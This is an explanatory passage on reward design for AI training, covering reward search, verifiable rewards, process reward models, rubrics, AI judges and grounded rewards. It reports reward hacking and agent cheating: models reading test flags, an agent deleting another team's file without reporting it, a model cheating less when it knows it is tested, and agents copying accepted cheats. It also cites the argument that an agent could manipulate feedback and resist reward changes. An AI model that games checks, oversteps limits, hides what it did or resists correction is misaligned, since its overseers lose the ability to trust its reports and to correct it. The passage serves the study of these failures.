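Training against a flawed reward model tends to help before it hurts, as Gao's curves show. When Sharma and colleagues used the Claude 2 reward model to choose among answers from a model instructed to be sycophantic, it picked more truthful answers than chance would. But for the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of its choices from 4,096 answers were sycophantic, compared with about 25% for a perfect judge.

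Learning a reward from people therefore moves the specification problem into the judge. The designer no longer has to write a formula for a good grasp, but has to decide where to put the camera, how long evaluators may look, what a log must show and how much weight a thumbs-up gets. A mistake in any of these can do as much harm as a mistake in a written reward. Someone had to notice the robot hand's trick before adding the white lines, and could just as well have fixed a written reward by adding a check for contact with the object.

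## Can programs and AI judges take the place of people?

A person has to notice when a robot hand only seems to hold an object. Human attention is slow and expensive, so developers try to use software instead. Language models write reward functions, programs check answers, and AI judges rate behaviour or compare replies. Each substitute weakens part of the case for human input, but people are usually still needed at another stage.

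### Language models that write rewards

Booth's participants tried about four rewards each in an hour, and a program can try hundreds. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, had the language model GPT-4 write rewards for simulated robots in a loop:

1. GPT-4 reads a description of the task and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward, and writes 16 reward functions.
2. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on each one.
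3. A *fitness function*, which comes with the task, scores every policy.
4. GPT-4 receives the best reward, its score and a record of how each part of that reward changed during training, and writes 16 revised versions.

Five rounds produce 80 rewards. The researchers ran the whole search five times per task, so each task took up to 400 training runs, which is practical only in a fast simulator.

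Across 29 tasks with ten kinds of robot, Eureka's rewards beat those written by the tasks' expert designers on 83% of the tasks. Without the record of the reward's parts, the average score on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%, because GPT-4 can tell from a single number that a reward failed but not which part to change. Eureka did better still when it started from an expert's reward. Ma and colleagues suggest that designers know which variables matter but are worse at combining them, which fits what Booth's participants did with four numbers.

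Eureka weakens the claim that richer written rewards tend to misstate the aim. The search tests every candidate reward against the fitness function, so a reward that teaches the robot to run in circles gets a low score and drops out. But a person wrote the fitness function, which for 20 of the 29 tasks is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Eureka therefore automates reward shaping but still needs someone to supply a correct sparse reward.

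Ma and colleagues also tried the loop without a fitness function. A person watched a simulated humanoid run and typed comments on its gait, and GPT-4 revised the reward to match. Of 20 people who compared videos, a large majority preferred this runner to a slightly faster one trained on the best automatic reward.

### Which refinements help?

Later methods have refined this loop, for example by adding search trees or breeding populations of rewards. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) introduces BIRD, a benchmark that runs 14 such methods on shared code. The researchers compared six of these methods on simulated tasks, using the same language model to write every reward. Five of the six trained 40 policies per search, and the sixth trained four.

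A method called REvolve, which breeds new rewards from several separate populations, came first on three of the four groups of tasks. No other method consistently beat the rest. The researchers then switched 30 design choices on one at a time, over nine tasks, and only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of the policy that scored highest on its own reward during training
- giving the language model a summary of the results
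- ranking rewards by whether the policy succeeded at the task
- showing the language model the last four turns of its work

Many of the researchers' own ideas made no clear difference. For instance, spreading the same number of rewards unevenly over the rounds changed average success by at most about three percentage points.

The researchers built two simple methods from their findings, and these took first and second place overall. The winner ranks rewards by a score that comes with the benchmark. The runner-up, ERA-U, uses no such score during its search and relies on an AI judge that looks at pictures of the robot. However, the researchers had chosen ERA-U's settings by measuring the task success of 24 versions on four of the tasks. ERA-U still came second when they left those tasks out, so the settings carry over to other tasks, but finding them required a human-written measure.

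### High scores and harmful behaviour

Two of the BIRD researchers also watched 257 clips of trained robots and rated how fully each robot completed its task. For most clips, they also rated how natural the behaviour looked. Of 75 clips that they rated high on completion, they rated 11 (15%) as clearly unnatural. Their completion ratings matched the benchmark scores well on some tasks and poorly on others:

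| Tasks | Correlation between human ratings and scores |
|---|---|
| Moving objects with a robot arm | 0.78 |
| Controlling simple simulated bodies | 0.57 |
| Helping a patient, for example with feeding | 0.36 |
| Walking and crawling as a humanoid | 0.26 |

One simulated robot had to scratch an itch on a patient's arm. It scored well on the benchmark's reward, but at one point it pressed on the arm with more than 3 kN of force, about the weight of 300 kg and enough to cause severe pain. On the humanoid tasks, 9 of 67 trained policies earned at least three quarters of the reward that counts as success, and the raters found all nine unnatural.

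The problem came from the benchmark's human-written reward as well as from the language model, since an automatic search can only be as good as the measure it uses. The researchers wrote two humanoid policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and both earned about as much of that reward as the trained policies.

The two raters agreed more about completion, with a correlation of 0.83, than about naturalness, at 0.54. Both raters were co-authors of the study, and the correlations are based on only 24 and 17 clips, respectively, that both rated. If the difference is real, it limits the premise that people recognise good behaviour when they see it, because they may agree that a robot has finished a task but disagree about whether it did so in the right way.

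### Judges that look at pictures

A *vision-language model* takes both images and text as input, so it can judge a robot's behaviour where nobody has written a fitness function. Yu and colleagues describe two ways to use one. The model can measure how closely each camera image matches a written description of the goal, which gives a graded reward at every step. It can also compare pairs of images, and a reward model can learn from these comparisons as it would from a person's. ERA-U instead gives the model 20 frames from an attempt and has it rate how far the robot got with the task.

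These judges cast doubt on the idea that recognising good behaviour requires a person. BIRD's results suggest that they recognise success fairly well when it is visible, as when a robot presses a button, but badly when it isn't. For example, a picture doesn't show how hard a robot is pressing on an arm. Human raters have the same difficulty. On the tasks with a patient, they gave an average completion score of 0.45, while the benchmark gave 0.24, because from the camera's distance the tool often appeared to be touching the right place.

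The AI judge was about as accurate as the human raters on poor policies. On the best ones, its average error nearly doubled, to about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the human raters' error stayed near 0.23. A search that relies on this judge therefore gets a weaker signal as its policies improve. The judge also scored clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome. A person noticed, and the researchers filmed those clips again.

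One remedy, used in ERA-U, is to give the judge measurements as well as pictures. A force reading would have revealed the robot's scratching. But someone first has to realise that force matters, and written rewards fail when people overlook this kind of thing.

### Programs that check the answer

In mathematics and programming, a program can often compare a final answer with the known one, run tests on code or check each line of a formal proof.

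In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how much a language model can learn from such checks. Its model R1-Zero attempted mathematics and programming problems, and simple rules set the reward by checking the answer and the format of the reply. This stage used no human-written solutions. R1-Zero's success rate on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 71.0% on problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. DeepSeek avoided a learned reward model here because it expected the language model to exploit one.

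A check of this kind costs little to run, gives the same result every time, and flattery can't change its result, so a model can train on millions of them. The starting point of 15.6% matters as much, because human writing had in effect guided the model before reinforcement learning began, and it found correct answers often enough to learn from them.

The reward is still sparse, because the model may write thousands of words and then receive a single yes or no. DeepSeek used group relative policy optimisation, which learns nothing from a group of attempts that all succeed, just as it learns nothing from one in which all fail. With groups of eight, the chance of a mixed result depends on how hard the problem is for the model:

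| Chance of success per attempt | Groups with a mixed result |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 99% | 8% |

Problems that are too easy are therefore as useless as ones that are too hard, and developers need a steady supply of new problems that match the model's current ability.

Where a reliable check exists, there is much less reason to define the goal through people's judgements, because someone can write down the right reward. People still choose the problems, supply the reference answers and write the tests. Even a proof checker guarantees only that a proof establishes the formal statement it was given. Suppose someone writes a theorem about whole numbers and accidentally includes the assumption that some number is both greater than 10 and less than 5. No such number exists, so the theorem is true whatever its conclusion, and the checker will accept a short, worthless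 proof.

DeepSeek returned to human judgement for the finished R1. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so the company added examples of readable reasoning. It also used reward models based on preferences to make R1's replies helpful and harmless.

### Passing the check without doing the task

A programmed check is a reward that someone has written down, so a system can satisfy it without doing what the designer wanted. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, measured how often this happens on 23 cybersecurity tasks, where the agent must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. The 22 models passed 41.5% of the time on average but solved the task legitimately only 26.1% of the time. In the other passes, they had looked up published solutions or read the flag from the test's own files. If a developer had used this checker as a training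 reward, about 37% of the rewards would have gone to cheating.

Telling the models not to cheat reduced cheating but did not stop it. With the sternest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, though four models cheated more.

The newest models differ enormously. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by a company that tests AI safety, reports how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker, gives further results:

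| Model | Runs with cheating | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | Gray Swan |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each | InternetUA |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% | Gray Swan |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% | Gray Swan |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% | InternetUA |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% | InternetUA |

Gray Swan's definition of cheating goes beyond tampering with a grader. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

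The low rates show that developers can make cheating rare on tests like these, but the models may behave differently elsewhere. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports tentative results in which Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs in one test environment. The rate fell to 7% when a line in the instructions said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). If a model cheats less when it knows it is being tested, a low cheating rate on a recognisable test is weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary work.

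Agents also learn to cheat from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. When the agents learned that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% did so after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated. A second automatic check can therefore reject a cheat without stopping other agents from copying it.

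Cheats pass the check by definition, so somebody also has to look for them. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses a language model to read each agent's reasoning and actions. It tested this monitor on examples of cheating that people had identified by hand. It treats the monitor's results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cheating. People therefore still decide what counts as cheating, even when software does nearly all the reading.

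### Scoring each step

A *process reward model* gives less sparse feedback than a single final verdict because it estimates how likely each step of a solution is to be correct. One way to score the whole solution is to multiply the estimates. If nine steps each have a 99% chance of being correct and one has a 20% chance, the solution scores 0.18, and the individual estimates show which step is most likely to be wrong.

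OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) trained a reward model on 800,000 human labels for individual steps in solutions. For each problem in a mathematics test, a language model wrote 1,860 solutions and the reward model picked one. It picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained only on final answers.

Paying people to label data is expensive, so later methods have a program produce the labels. Math-Shepherd (2023) stops after each step of a solution and has a language model finish it several times. If six of eight attempts reach the right answer from step 3 but only one of eight does from step 4, step 4 probably contains the mistake. Return redistribution uses the same idea, but with a learned prediction instead of repeated attempts. Math-Shepherd gives feedback on each step without human labelling, which weakens the premise that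 the right reward comes too late to learn from.

These labels are noisy, though, because a model can recover from a wrong step and reach the right answer, or make a mistake after a correct step. In 2025, researchers at Alibaba reported that such labels generally produced worse reward models than labels from people or from a language model acting as judge. DeepSeek tried process reward models for R1 but gave up on them, partly because it is hard to say what counts as a step and partly because the language model learned to exploit them.

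DeepSeek had more success with a judge that reads a whole proof. Its DeepSeekMath-V2 (November 2025) writes proofs in ordinary mathematical language, which a proof checker can't verify. One model grades each proof and lists its faults, and another checks that those faults are real. The system reached gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. The judge first learned from proofs graded by human experts. Later, the system labelled new proofs by having the judge examine each one many times. In a field where experts largely agree about what is correct, a judge can therefore learn from a few expert grades and then help label more work itself.

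### Writing a rubric for every question

Many useful replies have no single right answer. A *rubric* breaks the judgement into smaller questions that an AI judge can answer with yes or no. Each criterion has a weight, and the reward is

reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all positive weights)

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about chest pain. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 4 for asking about other symptoms and 2 for plain language, and deducts 6 for recommending a drug without asking about allergies. A reply in plain language that only tells the user to call an ambulance scores 12/16, or 0.75. A reply that earns all 16 points but also recommends a drug without asking about allergies scores 10/16, or 0.63.

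Rubrics challenge the idea that people can recognise a good answer but can't write down what makes it good. A doctor can say what a good answer to a particular medical question should contain, even though nobody can write one formula for all good medical advice. For HealthBench, a test that OpenAI published in 2025, 262 doctors wrote more than 48,000 criteria for 5,000 conversations. An AI judge agreed with doctors about whether replies met the criteria roughly as well as the doctors agreed with each other.

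Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics for training in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025). Their best model scored about 30% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than one trained on a judge's single overall score. A language model wrote the rubrics from reference answers, and rubrics written without those answers were less useful. Expert knowledge went into the material used to write the rubrics instead of into judging each reply.

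A rubric is a small written reward function and can go wrong in the same ways. If the penalty for the reckless recommendation were 2 instead of 6, the reply that includes it would score 0.88 and win. A model in training may also learn to add a sentence for every likely criterion, which raises the score and lengthens the answer without improving it. A bad rubric for one question is easier to correct than a bad reward function that covers every question, but there are far more rubrics to check.

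### AI judges in place of human raters

The most direct substitute for a human rater is an AI model that compares two replies. Anthropic introduced this method in 2022 with *Constitutional AI*. People wrote a short list of principles, and a language model chose which of two replies followed them better. Anthropic used these choices to train a reward model for harmlessness, but still relied on human comparisons for helpfulness.

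In *RLAIF* (2023), Google researchers tested whether AI judges could replace human raters. After training on AI comparisons, a model wrote summaries that people preferred to its earlier ones 71% of the time. With human comparisons, the figure was 73%, a difference that could be due to chance. At least for summaries, AI judges could do the raters' work for much less money.

Using an AI judge mostly changes the cost of feedback. The method still depends largely on human judgement being reliable, because an AI judge learns from human writing and often from human comparisons too. Developers also tend to choose a judge because it agrees with people. If people wrongly favour confident or flattering answers, a judge that agrees with them perfectly will do the same in every one of millions of comparisons.

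AI judges also have their own faults. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested judges that compare an answer with a reference solution. Many accepted replies that contained no answer, such as a single colon or a promise to solve the problem step by step. The researchers noticed this fault when a model in training stopped solving problems and produced only opening phrases of this kind. A human rater would not accept a colon as an answer, so replacing people with an AI judge can trade familiar errors for ones that people would not make.

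An AI judge can still be more reliable than the system it judges when checking an answer is easier than producing one. It can run code, look up a source or compare the answer with a reference. AI judges are weakest where no outside check exists, because they have little to rely on except what people have previously approved of.

### Should rewards come from the world?

David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, want to move away from both human and AI raters. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they object to human prejudgement, in which a person rates an action before seeing what it leads to. They argue that an agent trained this way can't discover strategies that its raters don't appreciate. They propose *grounded* rewards, which measure consequences in the world. A health assistant could learn from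 the user's resting heart rate and sleep, and a tutor from exam results.

AlphaGo's 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol gives the argument some support. AlphaGo played a move that expert commentators at first took for a mistake, and it went on to win the game. Training on the commentators' ratings would have discouraged that move, but training on wins did not. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o also fits the argument, because users gave the thumbs-up ratings before anyone knew how the advice would turn out.

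The limit is less strict than it may sound, because people can recognise better work than they can produce. Christiano's team trained a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip by comparing clips of its attempts, although they couldn't have demonstrated the movement themselves. The limit applies when people can no longer tell which of two strategies is better, even though measuring the results may still show a difference.

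Critics reply that someone has to choose which consequences to measure. The score in CoastRunners was a real consequence of the boat's actions and involved no human rater, but it rewarded driving in circles. A health assistant rewarded when its users have a low resting heart rate could learn to recommend drugs that slow the heart.

Silver and Sutton accept part of this. In their proposal, the user states a goal in ordinary language, a neural network combines the measurements into a reward, and the user's reports of satisfaction adjust that combination over time. They also count feedback as grounded when it comes from a person's own experience, such as a report of how a cake tasted after eating it. People would still set the goal and correct the reward, but they would judge results instead of plans, and a small amount of their input would guide a large amount of learning.

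Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in a 2025 response that this doesn't ensure that such an agent's aims stay in line with the user's. A capable agent that learns from reported satisfaction could score well by manipulating those reports, and it would have reason to stop anyone from changing a reward it already scores well on. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gives a more modest warning against accepting an automatic change as an improvement merely because it satisfies an evaluator. The BIRD researchers had found mistakes both in their task descriptions and in what the judge could see.

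Silver and Sutton expect people to correct a bad reward gradually, as they notice its effects. That works when the effects are quick, visible and reversible. In sepsis treatment, the outcome that matters takes 90 days to measure, and a doctor who waits for it before correcting the reward will have treated many more patients in the meantime.
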